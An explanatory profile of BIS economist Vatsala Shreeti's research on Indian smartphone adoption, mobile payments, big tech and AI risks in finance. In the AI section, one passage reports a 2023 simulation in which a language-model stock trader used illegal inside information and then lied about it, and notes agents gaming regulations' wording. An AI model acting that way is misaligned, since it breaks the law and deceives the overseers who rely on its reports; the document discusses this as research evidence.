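# Vatsala Shreeti, economist at the Bank for International Settlements

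## Who is Vatsala Shreeti, and what does she do at the BIS?

Vatsala Shreeti is an economist at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS). The BIS, based in Basel, Switzerland, is owned by central banks and serves them as a bank and a meeting place. Shreeti studies digital markets, focusing on why people adopt or hold back from a new technology and how the firms that sell it compete. Her early research was mostly about mobile phones and payments in India. Since 2024 she has also written about the use of artificial intelligence in finance and the companies that produce it.

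The BIS staff page *Vatsala Shreeti* lists her under Economic Analysis in the bank's Monetary and Economic Department. She joined the BIS in September 2022, two months after receiving her PhD from the Toulouse School of Economics in France. She is also a research affiliate of CESifo, an international network of economists based in Munich, and of the Financial Inclusion through Interoperability Initiative (FIT-IN). Interoperability here means that customers of different payment providers can pay each other, much as phone users can call people on other networks. The Toulouse School of Economics launched FIT-IN in 2020 to inform the design and regulation of digital payment systems, according to the school's *How did India's cash shortage impact mobile payments?* (2022).

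Université Toulouse Capitole lists Shreeti's doctoral thesis as *Three essays on technology adoption in emerging markets*. While a student, she drafted a paper on why so many Indians kept their basic phones as smartphones became cheaper. She presented it as *Smartphone Adoption, Subsidies and Complementary Markets* (2021) at an online doctoral workshop on the economics of digitisation in May 2021.

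### The economics behind her work

Shreeti's field is industrial organisation, the branch of economics that studies how firms compete and how markets are structured. Economists in this field study, for example, what determines the price of mobile data and how that price changes when a new operator enters the market. In an extreme case, Reliance Jio entered the Indian market in September 2016 with prices close to zero. Shreeti (2021) reports in *Smartphone adoption, technology subsidies and complementary markets* that the average price of a gigabyte in India fell from $11 in 2015 to $0.51 in 2018.

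Market power is a firm's ability to keep its price well above its costs without losing its customers to a rival. The only kiosk inside a stadium has it during a match. The steep fall in prices in India suggests that the older operators had some too, although Jio also brought a newer technology (4G), which may account for part of the drop.

A product has network effects if it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it, as a messaging app does. In her draft, Shreeti looked for something similar in smartphones, using a 2017 survey that recorded how many of a person's friends, up to five, owned one. People with more smartphone-owning friends were more likely to own one themselves, even after she allowed for income and schooling. But friends resemble each other in ways that a survey misses, so the correlation doesn't prove that friends' ownership was the cause.

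A bakery benefits from economies of scale. It pays the same for its oven whether it bakes fifty loaves a day or five hundred, so each loaf costs less when it bakes more. In digital markets, the equivalent of the oven may be a data centre or a piece of software, and serving one more customer can cost almost nothing.

"Big tech" usually means large technology companies whose main business is digital services, such as Alphabet, Amazon or Alibaba. Many people in China first encountered big tech in finance through Alipay, which started as a way to pay on Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace. A company like that enters finance with millions of existing customers. It then benefits from network effects and economies of scale, so a smaller rival may struggle to catch up even with a better product.

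### Investment treaties

The earliest paper on her publication list concerns bilateral investment treaties, in which two countries promise to protect each other's investors. These treaties usually let an investor who feels wronged take the host government to international arbitration instead of the local courts. India signed a number of them from the 1990s onwards. After several disputes went badly for it, the government withdrew from the old treaties and drew up a new model treaty that gives more weight to the rights of the state.

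In *The Impact of Bilateral Investment Treaties on FDI Inflows Into India*, Singh, Shreeti and Urdhwareshe (2022) examined what the country stood to lose by studying whether its old treaties had attracted foreign direct investment, the money that foreigners put into businesses they own or control. They studied only India, whereas most earlier research had pooled data from many countries, as they noted in the working-paper version (Singh, Shreeti and Urdhwareshe, 2020).

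They built on the gravity model, which economists borrowed from physics to explain trade. In the basic model, the flow between two countries grows with the size of their economies and shrinks with the distance between them. They added two variables, whether India had signed a treaty with a particular country and how many treaties it had signed in total. They estimated the model with the generalised method of moments, which economists often choose when cause and effect may run in both directions. That is a concern here because governments may sign treaties with the countries whose firms are already investing.

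Singh and colleagues could detect no effect from signing an individual treaty, but the total number signed to date did have an effect, and the statistical relationship was strong. They interpreted this as a spillover, in which investors everywhere, including those a new treaty did not cover, took it as a sign that India meant to protect foreign capital. They therefore urged caution about the change of policy.

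The reading is plausible, but it is hard to test with a running total of treaties. The total only rises while a country keeps signing, and much else in India was rising over the same years. Variables such as the size of the economy account for some of this, but perhaps not all. The data also come from the period when the treaties were in force, so the effect of leaving them has to be inferred, and investors may not respond to a withdrawal as they did to a signature.

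### The cash shortage of 2016

Her other study from outside the BIS is much closer to her later work. On the evening of 8 November 2016, India's prime minister announced without warning that the 500- and 1,000-rupee notes were no longer valid. These notes made up about 87% of the value of cash in circulation, and over 95% of transactions were in cash. People had until the end of December to exchange or deposit their old notes, within strict limits, and banks struggled to stock cash machines with new ones. The supply of cash recovered within about six months.

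In *Short Term Cost of Cash and Mobile Financial Services*, Costa, Pisu and Shreeti (2022) treated the episode as a natural experiment to study whether people who have to do without cash for a while start paying by phone and keep doing so. The shock hit everyone on the same night, which left no unaffected group for comparison. Shreeti and her co-authors, both economists at the OECD, therefore compared people and places that were more exposed with others that were less so, before and after the event. This method is called difference-in-differences.

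They first compared 21 states, using monthly Google search data from 2014 to 2020 on 126 electronic payment platforms. They measured exposure by the share of workers with paid leave. Where few have it, more people work informally and receive their wages in cash. Searches rose more in the more informal states, but only from November 2016 to January 2017. For each additional 10 percentage points of workers with paid leave, the rise was smaller by about 122 hits a month. This estimate is 2.3 times its standard error, so it is significant at the usual 95% level but not at the 99% level they report.

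They then studied individuals, using a national survey of roughly 45,000 people a year from 2014 to 2018. Old notes could only be returned at a bank branch, so they classed anyone living more than a kilometre from the nearest branch as highly exposed. The table shows the estimated effect on the probability that a highly exposed person had used a phone for a financial transaction, relative to people living closer to a bank.

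| Effect, in percentage points | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.9 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Women | 4.9 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| Men | 2.4 | 0.3 | 1.8 |

Costa and colleagues rightly called the effects relatively small. They also concluded that the effects persisted and that the difference between women and men was striking, though they had no data that could explain it. Indian men were still about twice as likely as women to use mobile transactions in 2018, so a push that worked better on women would interest anyone trying to close that gap.

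Both conclusions need some care because respondents were asked whether they had *ever* used a mobile phone for a financial transaction. Someone who tried it once in December 2016 and then went back to cash for good would still answer yes in 2018. The persistence in the table may therefore reflect continued use or only past use, and the answers can't distinguish between them.

The finding about women has its own weakness. Difference-in-differences works only if the two groups were on similar paths before the shock. They were for men, whose 2015 estimate is close to zero. But the 2015 estimate for women is already about half as large as the 2016 estimate and narrowly misses statistical significance, so some of the catching up among women far from a bank may have begun before the notes disappeared. The 2014 baseline is also shaky, because the distance to a bank is missing for more than half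 of the people surveyed that year.

### The BIS and its publications

The BIS was founded in 1930, and its members are central banks from 63 jurisdictions. It provides banking services to central banks, brings them together with financial regulators, and hosts committees that draw up international standards. It has no retail customers and does not set any country's interest rates. Its economists write largely for central banks and regulators. *In-depth analysis and insights* (2025), a chapter of the BIS's annual report, describes the bank's research as support for the policymaking of its shareholders, the central banks. This helps explain why a paper by Shreeti on cloud computing, for example, may end by discussing what regulators could do.

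The Monetary and Economic Department does much of this research and puts its name to the *BIS Quarterly Review*, a journal on banking and financial markets. Shreeti has published there and in three other BIS series:

- Working Papers are technical studies, with the data, model or literature set out at length. Many later become journal articles.
- Bulletins are, in the words of the BIS, "short, topical notes" on current events in banking, markets and the wider economy. They run to a few pages and contain little technical detail.
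- BIS Papers are longer than Bulletins and usually closer to policy than Working Papers. The series also includes contributions to meetings of central bankers.

Publications in these three series carry a disclaimer that the views are those of the authors and not necessarily those of the BIS. News reports often skip over it, so a headline that "the BIS" has warned about something may rest on a note by three of its economists, which the bank's member central banks have never endorsed. The disclaimer also lets the authors raise a possibility, or criticise a market, without committing the institution.

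### Co-authors and main publications

Shreeti usually writes with others. Of the BIS publications on *Vatsala Shreeti*, her author page in the public economics research catalogue RePEc, she wrote only one alone, the Working Paper on smartphones. Economists tend to list authors alphabetically, as she and her co-authors do in nearly all of these papers, so her place near the end of the author list doesn't indicate her share of the work.

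Shreeti's most frequent co-authors are her BIS colleagues Jon Frost, who works on financial technology and digital money, and Leonardo Gambacorta, who works on banking, monetary policy and financial innovation. Iñaki Aldasoro, also at the BIS, studies banks and financial stability. Aldasoro, Gambacorta and Shreeti wrote the main paper on AI in finance with two specialists from outside the BIS. Anton Korinek is an economist at the University of Virginia known for his work on the economics of advanced AI, and Merlin Stein is a researcher in AI governance. Kumar Rishabh, an economist who also researches financial technology, wrote with Frost and Shreeti about the largest firms in AI.

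| Year | Publication | Co-authors | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | *The Impact of Bilateral Investment Treaties on FDI Inflows Into India* | Singh, Urdhwareshe | *Foreign Trade Review* |
| 2022 | *Short Term Cost of Cash and Mobile Financial Services* | Costa, Pisu | Toulouse working paper |
| 2023 | *Mobile payments and interoperability* | Bianchi, Bouvard, Gomes, Rhodes | BIS Working Paper 1092; *Information Economics and Policy* |
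| 2023 | *Big techs in finance* | Doerr, Frost, Gambacorta | BIS Working Paper 1129 |
| 2024 | *Tracing the adoption of digital technologies* | none | BIS Working Paper 1166 |
| 2024 | *Fast payments* | Frost, Koo Wilkens, Kosse, Velásquez | *BIS Quarterly Review* |
| 2024 | *Intelligent financial system* | Aldasoro, Gambacorta, Korinek, Stein | BIS Working Paper 1194; *Journal of Financial Stability* (2025) |
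| 2025 | *The AI supply chain* | Gambacorta | BIS Papers 154 |
| 2025 | *Artificial intelligence and human capital* | Bell, Gadanecz, Gambacorta, Perez-Cruz | BIS Bulletin 100 |
| 2025 | *Pricing in fast payments* | Aurazo, Banka, Galicia, Ramteke, Tanaka | BIS Working Paper 1295 |
| 2026 | *Global giants in the AI supply chain* | Frost, Rishabh | BIS Bulletin 122 |

AI first appears in the list in 2024 and is the subject of most later entries. She has also continued her earlier work, with the paper on the pricing of fast payments (systems that move money between accounts within seconds) and a 2025 Bulletin on issuing government bonds as digital tokens.

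## What did her research on phones, payments and big tech find?

In the one BIS paper she wrote alone, *Tracing the adoption of digital technologies* (2024), Shreeti studied why smartphones spread in emerging markets. She considered income growth, changes in inequality, the expansion of 4G coverage, the entry of foreign manufacturers and improvements in the phones. She found that changes in the income distribution and in phone quality mattered most.

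The evidence comes from India. The paper grew out of the first chapter of her thesis, and the thesis summary in the Toulouse School of Economics' *Vatsala SHREETI's PhD Thesis, July 7th* (2022) gives the same result for the Indian market. Her 2021 draft describes the data and an early version of the model, but its findings were quite different.

### The Indian handset market

For the draft, Shreeti used quarterly prices, sales and technical features of 9,534 handset models from 89 companies, which the market research firm IDC collected between 2007 and mid-2018. She added the average income of each percentile of the population from the World Inequality Database, and figures on the cost and use of mobile data from India's telecoms regulator.

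The average smartphone cost nearly 40% of a year's average income in 2007 and 8% in 2017. Yet feature phones, the basic handsets for calls, texts and a little browsing, still made up more than half of sales. Over the same years, incomes rose, inequality widened, Chinese firms such as Xiaomi and Oppo arrived, and mobile data became very cheap. With so much changing at once, nobody could identify the cause from the sales figures alone. Shreeti therefore built a structural model, which describes how buyers and sellers choose. After fitting it to the data, she could change one condition while holding the others constant.

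### How the model works

The model starts with the utility, or satisfaction, that buyer *i* would get from handset *j*. Leaving out the terms for brand and quarter, the draft's version is roughly:

uᵢⱼ = βxⱼ − (a/Yᵢ)pⱼ + γdⱼ + ξⱼ + εᵢⱼ

Here x stands for features such as screen size and memory, p for the price, Y for the buyer's income and d for spending on mobile data. ξ covers qualities that buyers can see but that are missing from the data, such as the phone's shape, and ε is the buyer's personal taste. Dividing by income makes a given price matter more to a poorer buyer. In the draft's estimates, the poorest 1% of Indians were about thirty times as sensitive to price as the richest 1%.

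Each buyer picks the option with the highest utility, and not buying counts as zero. Because ε is random, the model gives a probability for each choice. If V is everything in the formula except ε, the probability that buyer *i* picks handset *j* is:

sᵢⱼ = exp(Vᵢⱼ) / (1 + Σₖ exp(Vᵢₖ))

This is the logit formula. A mixed logit model averages it over different buyers, in this case 100 simulated ones, one for each income percentile. Shreeti also grouped the handsets into smartphones and feature phones, so that a buyer who gives up one smartphone is more likely to switch to another than to a feature phone. She estimated the strength of this tendency at 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the two groups compete only weakly with each other.

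In an invented example, half of all buyers earn $1,000 a year, half earn $2,500, and *a* is 50. A feature phone costs $60 and has features worth 2 units of utility. A smartphone costs $120 and has features worth 3. The smartphone's V is 3 − (50/1,000) × 120 = −3 for a poorer buyer and 0.6 for a richer one. The grouping makes no difference here because there is only one phone of each type.

| Choice (invented figures) | Income $1,000 | Income $2,500 | Whole market |
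|---|---|---|---|
| Feature phone, $60 | 25.9% | 44.1% | 35.0% |
| Smartphone, $120 | 3.5% | 36.1% | 19.8% |
| No purchase | 70.5% | 19.8% | 45.2% |
| Smartphone, if it cost $100 | 9.0% | 45.7% | 27.4% |

Estimating *a* from real data is hard because manufacturers charge more for phones that people like, including for reasons not captured in the data. Expensive phones may then sell well, and a simple regression would make it look as if buyers hardly mind high prices. Shreeti therefore needed an instrument, a variable that affects a phone's price but not its quality. She used the features of competing phones, since a firm with close rivals has to accept a thinner margin.

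The estimation then proceeds by trial and error. For each guess at the parameters, a computer finds the average utilities that reproduce the actual market shares and uses them to calculate the hidden quality ξ of every phone. The best guess leaves ξ as unrelated as possible to the instruments. Steven Berry, James Levinsohn and Ariel Pakes developed this approach in 1995 to study car prices, and *Tracing the adoption of digital technologies* cites their work.

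On the supply side, each firm sets the prices of all its phones to maximise its profit, taking its rivals' prices as given. Manufacturers don't publish the cost of making each model, so Shreeti inferred it from the price. For a firm with a single phone, the best price satisfies:

p − c = s / |∂s/∂p|

The left side is the margin over the cost *c*, and the right side is the phone's market share divided by the share it would lose if the price rose by a dollar. The smartphone in the example has 19.8% of the market and would lose about 0.315 percentage points, so its margin is about $63 and its cost about $57. A firm with several phones can charge a little more, because some of the buyers it loses on one model will buy another of its models.

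A counterfactual simulation changes one input, such as incomes, and solves the model again. Firms reset their prices and buyers respond until no firm wants to change its price.

### What drove adoption, and what would speed it up

In the draft, Shreeti simulated smartphone sales in early 2015 as if buyers had the lower and more equal incomes of 2007. Sales fell by only 0.9%. This is a surprisingly small effect for a model in which sensitivity to price depends so heavily on income, and by the time of her thesis she had concluded that income was central. She had labelled the draft's simulations as work in progress and had not yet run those for foreign entry.

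The largest effect in the draft came from the market for mobile data. She simulated the early 2015 smartphone market with data spending at its early 2017 level, after Reliance Jio's entry. Smartphone sales rose by 68.6%, and their share of all handset sales went from 42% to 55%. She attributed this to more competition between phone networks. But spending is price multiplied by quantity, and in the draft's figures it fell for 2G and 3G users while rising from zero to $1.43 a month for 4G. The simulation therefore combines the effects of cheaper data and the arrival of a better network.

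The 2024 paper ranks 4G coverage, one of its five factors, below income and device quality. Foreign entry also ranks lower, even though the Chinese firms that arrived from 2014 had nearly half of India's handset market by the end of the period. This could be because many of their customers would otherwise have bought a similar phone from another firm. Foreign competition may also have pushed existing firms to improve their phones, in which case some of its effect would be counted as better quality.

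Shreeti then compared ways for a government to speed up smartphone adoption. Cutting value added tax by 9 percentage points would enlarge the smartphone market by 10%. A subsidy for people on low incomes could achieve the same growth and cost the government less than the tax cut or a subsidy for everyone. Almost all of the subsidy would reach consumers instead of ending up in higher prices.

The invented example shows why targeting is cheaper. If a $20 subsidy goes to everyone and shop prices stay the same, smartphone purchases per 100 people rise from 19.8 to 27.4, and the subsidy costs about $547, or $72 for each additional buyer. Most of the money goes to people who would have bought a smartphone anyway. If only the poorer half qualify, the total cost is $90, or $33 for each additional buyer. A real scheme would also have to pay to identify the poorer buyers and stop them from reselling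 their phones.

In the draft, a $16 subsidy per smartphone raised the smartphone share by 8 to 10 percentage points in the years after 2013, but by no more than 4 points before that. Early smartphones were so expensive that $16 made little difference.

These results rest on some strong assumptions. In the draft, one-eighth of working-age adults make a fresh decision each quarter, which amounts to everyone choosing once every two years. Real buyers can see that phones are getting cheaper and may wait. The income data stop in 2015, so Shreeti assumed that incomes kept growing at their earlier average rate. The instruments work only if a phone's hidden quality is unrelated to its listed features, but a firm that puts a better camera in a phone may well improve its design too. The draft's model also leaves out the influence of friends, which her own survey evidence suggested could matter.

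### Samsung and the dual-SIM phone

She has since applied the same kind of model to a puzzle about patents on dual-SIM phones, which hold two SIM cards so that their owners can use whichever network is cheaper for a particular call. Samsung was one of two firms that introduced them in India in 2007. It held patents on the technology in other countries but didn't seek them in India, where local brands such as Micromax quickly copied the idea. Dual-SIM phones' share of handsets sold rose from 0.2% in 2007 to 94% in 2016.

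Mohapatra and Shreeti (2026), in *Imitation and the diffusion of innovation*, argue that Samsung earned more because of the copying. They estimate that buyers valued the feature at minus $74 in early 2007, meaning that a phone with it had to be $74 cheaper to make up for it. The value rose to zero by early 2011 and $21 by the end of 2016. They call this preference discovery. Cheap imitations introduced the feature to people who would not have considered a Samsung, and Samsung then sold phones to buyers who had come to want it. They calculate that Samsung would have earned about $2.6 billion less over the decade if it had held a patent.

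This figure depends on one small regression. Mohapatra and Shreeti tried to separate the effect of imitators from that of time by relating their estimates of how much buyers liked the feature in each of 40 quarters to the number of firms selling it and a time trend. The number of firms had a clear positive effect, while the trend was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero. But firms also enter a market because customers want the product, so causation could run the other way.

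The authors then carried the negative trend into their simulation of a world with a patent, so Indians in the simulation like dual-SIM phones less and less for ten years. That is hard to believe, since the feature saves them money. The authors also recalculated market shares but do not describe any change in Samsung's prices, even though a monopolist gains from a patent mainly by being free to charge more.

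In earlier work for her thesis, Shreeti and a co-author studied the same episode and reached the opposite conclusion about Samsung. According to the Toulouse School of Economics, they found that imitation "reduced the innovator's profit substantially" and that consumer prices would have been 22% higher without it. The evidence that consumers gained from cheaper phones looks fairly solid, but whether Samsung also gained seems to depend on how the model treats changing tastes. Mohapatra and Shreeti mention open-source AI models as a similar case, but AI developers would need better evidence than this before giving their work away.

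### Should payment providers have to connect?

Costa and colleagues studied what makes a person start paying by phone, and Shreeti's other work on payments deals mostly with the firms and public bodies that run the systems. *Mobile Payments and Interoperability* (Bianchi, Bouvard and colleagues, 2021) reviews what economic theory implies about interoperability. It distinguishes several kinds, including letting customers of one phone company use another's payment service and letting users send money to someone on a rival service.

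Suppose one payment provider has 80 customers and its rival has 20. If the two services don't connect, a customer of the large one can pay 79 people and a customer of the small one only 19. If they do connect, every customer can pay the other 99. All the customers are better off, but the large provider loses its main selling point, so it may refuse to connect. A phone company can also reserve its payment service for its own subscribers, which gives people a reason to stay with its network. Economists call this tying, and a firm can use it to extend its strength in one market to another.

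A rule that forces providers to connect is most useful when one of them already dominates and its customers would find it hard to leave. The rule can backfire in a young market. Providers often charge very little at first to build a customer base that will be valuable later, and they have less reason to do so if every rival can reach the same customers. They may also invest less in the local agents who exchange cash for mobile money if competitors can use those agents too. A dominant provider that must connect can still charge high fees for transfers to its rival. Drawing on behavioural economics, Bianchi and colleagues add that a provider has little reason to lower these fees if customers overlook them.

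### Fast payments

Central banks can also build or sponsor a shared system that connects everyone from the start, as with fast payment systems such as India's UPI and Brazil's Pix. In *Fast payments* (2024), Frost, Shreeti and their co-authors compared these systems across countries and found that people used them more where firms other than banks could take part, where the central bank owned the system, and where the system served more purposes and had more links abroad.

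Copying these features may not produce the same result for another central bank. Popular systems attract new uses and foreign partners, so some of the features may be consequences of success. Countries also differ in ways that are hard to measure. For example, a central bank that runs its own system may also have the power to make banks join, as Brazil's did with the large banks when it launched Pix in 2020. There are few systems to compare, and many features tend to occur together, so the study is more useful for suggesting what to try than for estimating what any one feature would add.

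In 2022 Shreeti wrote a policy paper on charges for debit cards and UPI, in response to a discussion paper from India's central bank, according to the Toulouse School of Economics' *FIT IN Initiative*. She drew on the economics of two-sided markets, in which a service needs two groups of users, here the people who pay and the shops that accept payment. How the operator divides the cost between the two groups matters, as well as the total. A small charge may send shoppers back to cash, while a shop may accept a fee because it gains customers or handles less cash. If the fee is too high, small shops refuse the service and shoppers lose interest in it.

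*Pricing in fast payments* (2025), by Aurazo, Shreeti and colleagues, extended the subject to fast payment systems in general and covers the theory and practice of pricing them. The operator may charge banks, and banks may charge each other and their customers. In 2020 India set the merchant fee for UPI at zero. This helped the service spread, but taxpayers or the banks' other business had to cover the banks' costs. A free system can also be hard for a private competitor to challenge, even one with a better product.

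### Big tech in finance

Big techs already had customers when they entered payments. In *Big techs in finance* (2023), Doerr, Frost, Gambacorta and Shreeti describe a feedback loop between data, network effects and activities. An online marketplace, for example, collects data on what its users buy and sell and uses it to improve its services. Better services attract more users, and network effects bring in still more. The larger business can then add activities such as payments or loans, which produce more data.

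The loop can benefit users by making it easier to get credit. A bank often asks a small business for collateral, such as a building that it can seize if the business fails to repay. A shopkeeper who rents a stall has no such asset, and perhaps no credit history either. A company that handles the stall's sales can see how well it is doing each day and lend on that basis. It can also collect repayments directly from the takings, and a borrower who depends on the platform for customers has a strong reason not to default.

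The last of these advantages is also a reason to worry, because a shopkeeper who depends on the platform has little power to bargain over the interest rate. A rival lender may be willing to charge less but lack the data to judge the risk. Doerr and colleagues weigh gains in efficiency and access to finance against market power and the loss of privacy, and expect countries to make different trade-offs. Letting customers take their data to another lender would help competition, but it would also share sensitive information more widely.

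Big tech companies also pose a risk to financial stability. If millions of people rely on one company for shopping, payments and loans, the effects of its failure would spread well beyond finance. A platform may also arrange loans that banks then fund, which leaves it with less to lose if borrowers default. Banking rules don't fully cover these risks because they were written mostly for firms that take deposits and hold loans themselves.

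### Government bonds as digital tokens

In a 2025 BIS Bulletin, *Tokenisation of government bonds*, Aldasoro, Shreeti and four colleagues assessed the case for issuing government debt as tokens, which are digital records of ownership on a programmable platform. Such a platform can exchange a bond for money in a single step, so neither side has to deliver first and trust the other to follow. The bond and the money have to be on the same platform or on linked ones, which is another interoperability problem.

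## How do she and her co-authors expect AI to change finance?

Shreeti's main work on AI in finance starts from the idea that a financial system processes information. Each lender or investor knows a little about which borrowers are reliable and which businesses are likely to do well. Their loans and trades combine this knowledge into prices, such as interest rates and share prices, which influence where money goes. *Intelligent financial system* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2024) compares this system to a brain. On this view, better information technology should make finance more efficient, but it may also create new ways for it to go wrong.

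The June 2024 working paper combines other people's research with scenarios and a thought experiment, so the amount of evidence for its claims varies a good deal. Shreeti and her co-authors collected no data of their own for it.

### From fixed rules to AI agents

The oldest kind of AI in finance follows rules that people wrote, such as refusing a loan if the repayments would exceed a set share of income. Such a program is easy to check but rigid. A machine learning system finds its own patterns in past data, such as the records of borrowers who defaulted. It can use far more information, but even its developers may not be able to explain why it turned someone down. Generative AI can also read documents and images and converse with customers. An AI agent takes actions to achieve a goal, with little human intervention.

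Aldasoro and colleagues follow these technologies through four functions of finance. The table shows the main uses they identify.

| | Lending | Insurance | Asset management | Payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Risk analysis | Risk analysis | Automated trading, index funds | Fraud detection |
| Machine learning | Credit scoring, cheaper loan approval | Pricing of risk, cheaper claims processing | Predicting returns, high-frequency trading | Detecting money laundering, managing liquidity |
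| Generative AI | Scoring from unstructured data, customer support | Risk analysis from new kinds of data | Automated advice, virtual assistants | Better identity checks |
| AI agents | Designing and selling new products | Designing and selling new products | Faster processing of information | Faster payments, fraud prevention |

The same uses bring problems. A credit-scoring system that learns from past decisions may repeat the discrimination in them. In asset management, a fund that pays to trade a fraction of a second faster gains mostly at the expense of slower funds, which then have to spend more too. *Financial intelligence* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2024), a later summary of the paper, gives the example of insurers that use data from wearable devices and home sensors to price risk more accurately, though customers have to give up some privacy.

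AI spread first to tasks with plenty of digital data and quick feedback. High-frequency trades make or lose money within seconds, while a lender may wait years to learn whether a mortgage was a mistake. Shreeti and her co-authors expect autonomous systems to move into slower markets, such as bonds, as they become more capable. In mid-2024, the new generation of agents were mainly prototypes that wrote software.

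Shreeti presented the paper at a workshop in Vienna a week after its publication. The main tables of opportunities and challenges in the slides by Aldasoro and colleagues go only as far as generative AI. They omit agents, the most speculative part of the paper.

### How AI could destabilise markets

Finance had trouble with automatic decisions long before machine learning. In October 1987, many American institutions used portfolio insurance, in which a computer program sells shares once their price falls below a set level. When prices fell, the programs sold shares, which lowered prices further and triggered more sales. This led to the largest one-day percentage fall in US share prices on record.

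In a hypothetical example, ten funds each have a program that sells when the price falls to a set level, the first at $99, the second at $98, and so on down to $90. Each sale lowers the price by $1. If bad news takes the price from $100 to $99, the first fund sells and the price falls to $98, which makes the second fund sell, and so on until the price reaches $89. If the triggers were $2 apart, the first sale would take the price to $98, where no other program would sell. The same bad news therefore lowers the price by $2 or $11, depending on how similar the funds' rules are.

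The 1987 crash is the paper's strongest evidence, but portfolio insurance can't fully explain it, because markets also fell sharply in countries where few investors used it.

Machine learning can make firms alike in less visible ways. Collecting large datasets involves economies of scale, so a few companies supply much of the data, and models that learn from the same data may make the same mistakes. Firms may also choose similar algorithms without knowing it, which Aldasoro and colleagues call model herding. They cite research that attributes much of the hedge fund crisis of August 2007 to it. When a firm loses money, its lenders do too, and a fault at a shared AI supplier could hit many firms at once. If nobody can explain what the models are doing, regulators may notice problems too late.

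Generative AI could extend this to ordinary savers. If most automated advisers use the same few underlying models, they may give millions of people much the same advice. The new kinds of data also tend to have a short history, so a model that judges borrowers by their online activity may have been trained without any data from a deep recession.

Shreeti and her co-authors worry about AI agents with narrow goals. An agent whose only goal is profit has no reason to avoid destabilising a market. Requiring it to obey financial regulations may not be enough, because a very capable agent could find ways to comply with their wording while defeating their purpose. As evidence, the authors cite a 2023 simulation by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, in which a language model working as a stock trader used inside information it knew to be illegal and then lied about it. The simulation shows that such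 behaviour is possible, but one simulated trader isn't enough to estimate how common it would be in a bank.

Researchers have since tested the claims about herding, with mixed results. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated an experiment first run with 32 finance professionals, replacing them with four language models. Each participant received a private clue about an asset's value and could see how others had traded. The models followed their own clue in 61–97% of decisions, compared with 46–51% for the professionals. Others' trades overrode the clue in 0–9% of the models' decisions, compared with about 20% of the professionals'. When the models departed from their clue, they usually traded against the crowd.

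This is good news about one kind of herding, in which investors copy each other. But a hundred investors who give the same report to the same model could all sell at the same moment without copying anyone. Hansen and Lee acknowledge that they did not study this problem, which Shreeti and her co-authors mostly have in mind. Hansen and Lee also found that models would follow the crowd when they were instructed to maximise profit and following it was profitable. A bank would probably give such instructions.

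*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) comes closer to the original worry. It gave seven language models the same 64 market scenarios, which varied the price trend, volatility, analysts' views and the gap between the price and the asset's underlying value. The more capable two models were, the more their trades coincided in ways that failed to correct the price. Sharing a provider made no statistically significant difference, but with only 21 pairs of models, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Still, if capability itself makes models behave alike, a bank can't avoid the problem just by choosing a different provider from its rivals.

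The type of AI matters too. In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) simulated investors deciding whether to withdraw their money from a fund. Some were Q-learning algorithms, which learn by trial and error, and these all withdrew even when the fund was healthy. An algorithm that stayed invested during a default received nothing, while withdrawing always paid a small amount, so each bad experience made it more likely to withdraw. Investors that used language models never withdrew from a healthy fund. But when the fund's condition was middling, identical models with identical instructions made different predictions about what the others would do, and the number of withdrawals was unpredictable.

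The evidence for the feared uniform behaviour is good for some trading algorithms and less consistent for language models. All three studies used artificial markets. The Bank of England is running its own simulations, with herding as a focus, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

### Would AI agents have made 2008 worse?

In an appendix, Aldasoro and colleagues imagine that AI agents were widespread before the 2008 financial crisis. They take six causes of the crisis from earlier research and consider how agents might have affected each.

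Before the crisis, banks bundled mortgages into securities and badly underestimated the chance that many borrowers would default together. AI agents could have examined far more information about the loans. But if most of them had similar training, they might have shared the same blind spot, and someone might have manipulated them. Shreeti and her co-authors think agents would have had little effect on the poor sharing of risk, though the securities might have become even more complicated. They also expect little effect on the weak oversight of rating agencies, though agents might have made that oversight slightly easier.

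The system was also too complex for regulators to follow. Agents would have added to the complexity, though regulators could have used AI as well. Banks depended on each other in ways that few people understood. Agents might have tied them together more tightly or spotted the dangerous connections in advance. Finally, many people in the mortgage business earned money from loans whose losses would fall on someone else. The authors think agents' goals could have matched the public interest better or worse than those of the professionals they replaced.

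They conclude that widespread use of agents could make a crisis more likely. Their answers for the individual causes are more balanced, since every substantial effect they expect could either raise or lower the risk. They are pessimistic overall because they think that in 2024 a few similar systems dominated, outsiders could see little of how those systems worked, and researchers had mostly not solved the problem of aligning them with human goals. The exercise is useful as a list of things to check before giving agents more freedom, but no one can test its conclusions.

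### Two scenarios for the wider economy

AI could also harm banks that barely use it, by disrupting the people and firms that owe them money. Shreeti and her co-authors cite a precedent from the 1920s, when they say farm machinery displaced more than 10% of American workers from agriculture and led to widespread mortgage defaults, which contributed to the Great Depression. They give no source for this. The more usual explanation for the farm defaults is that crop prices collapsed after the First World War, soon after many farmers had borrowed heavily to buy land.

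In their optimistic scenario, AI raises productivity without putting large numbers of people out of work. Several experiments support the claim about productivity. Aldasoro and colleagues highlight one in which programmers with up to a year's experience produced much more code after getting access to an AI assistant, while the gains for experienced programmers were less clear. The experiment measured lines of code over six weeks, which reflects speed more than the value of the work.

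AI's effect on inflation depends on what people expect. If households and firms don't foresee how much AI will raise output, supply grows before demand does and inflation falls at first. Later, higher incomes raise demand, and central banks may have to increase interest rates. Faster growth would also make existing debts easier to repay.

In the disruptive scenario, AI becomes able to do almost all the work that people do. Output grows rapidly, but human labour loses much of its value. The authors describe six ways in which this could cause financial stress.

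| Disruption | Financial stress | Support in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Labour loses value | Consumers default | Some decline in labour's share of income; an experiment on writing tasks |
| Revenue moves to AI-based companies | Older companies default | A prediction by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman |
| Growth and prices accelerate | Interest rates surge and credit quality falls | Economic theory |
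| Governments collect less tax on work | Doubts about public debt | Reasoning from current tax systems |
| Some countries fall behind in AI | Their exports buy fewer imports | Economic theory |
| Political discontent | Further instability | An essay on AI and democracy |

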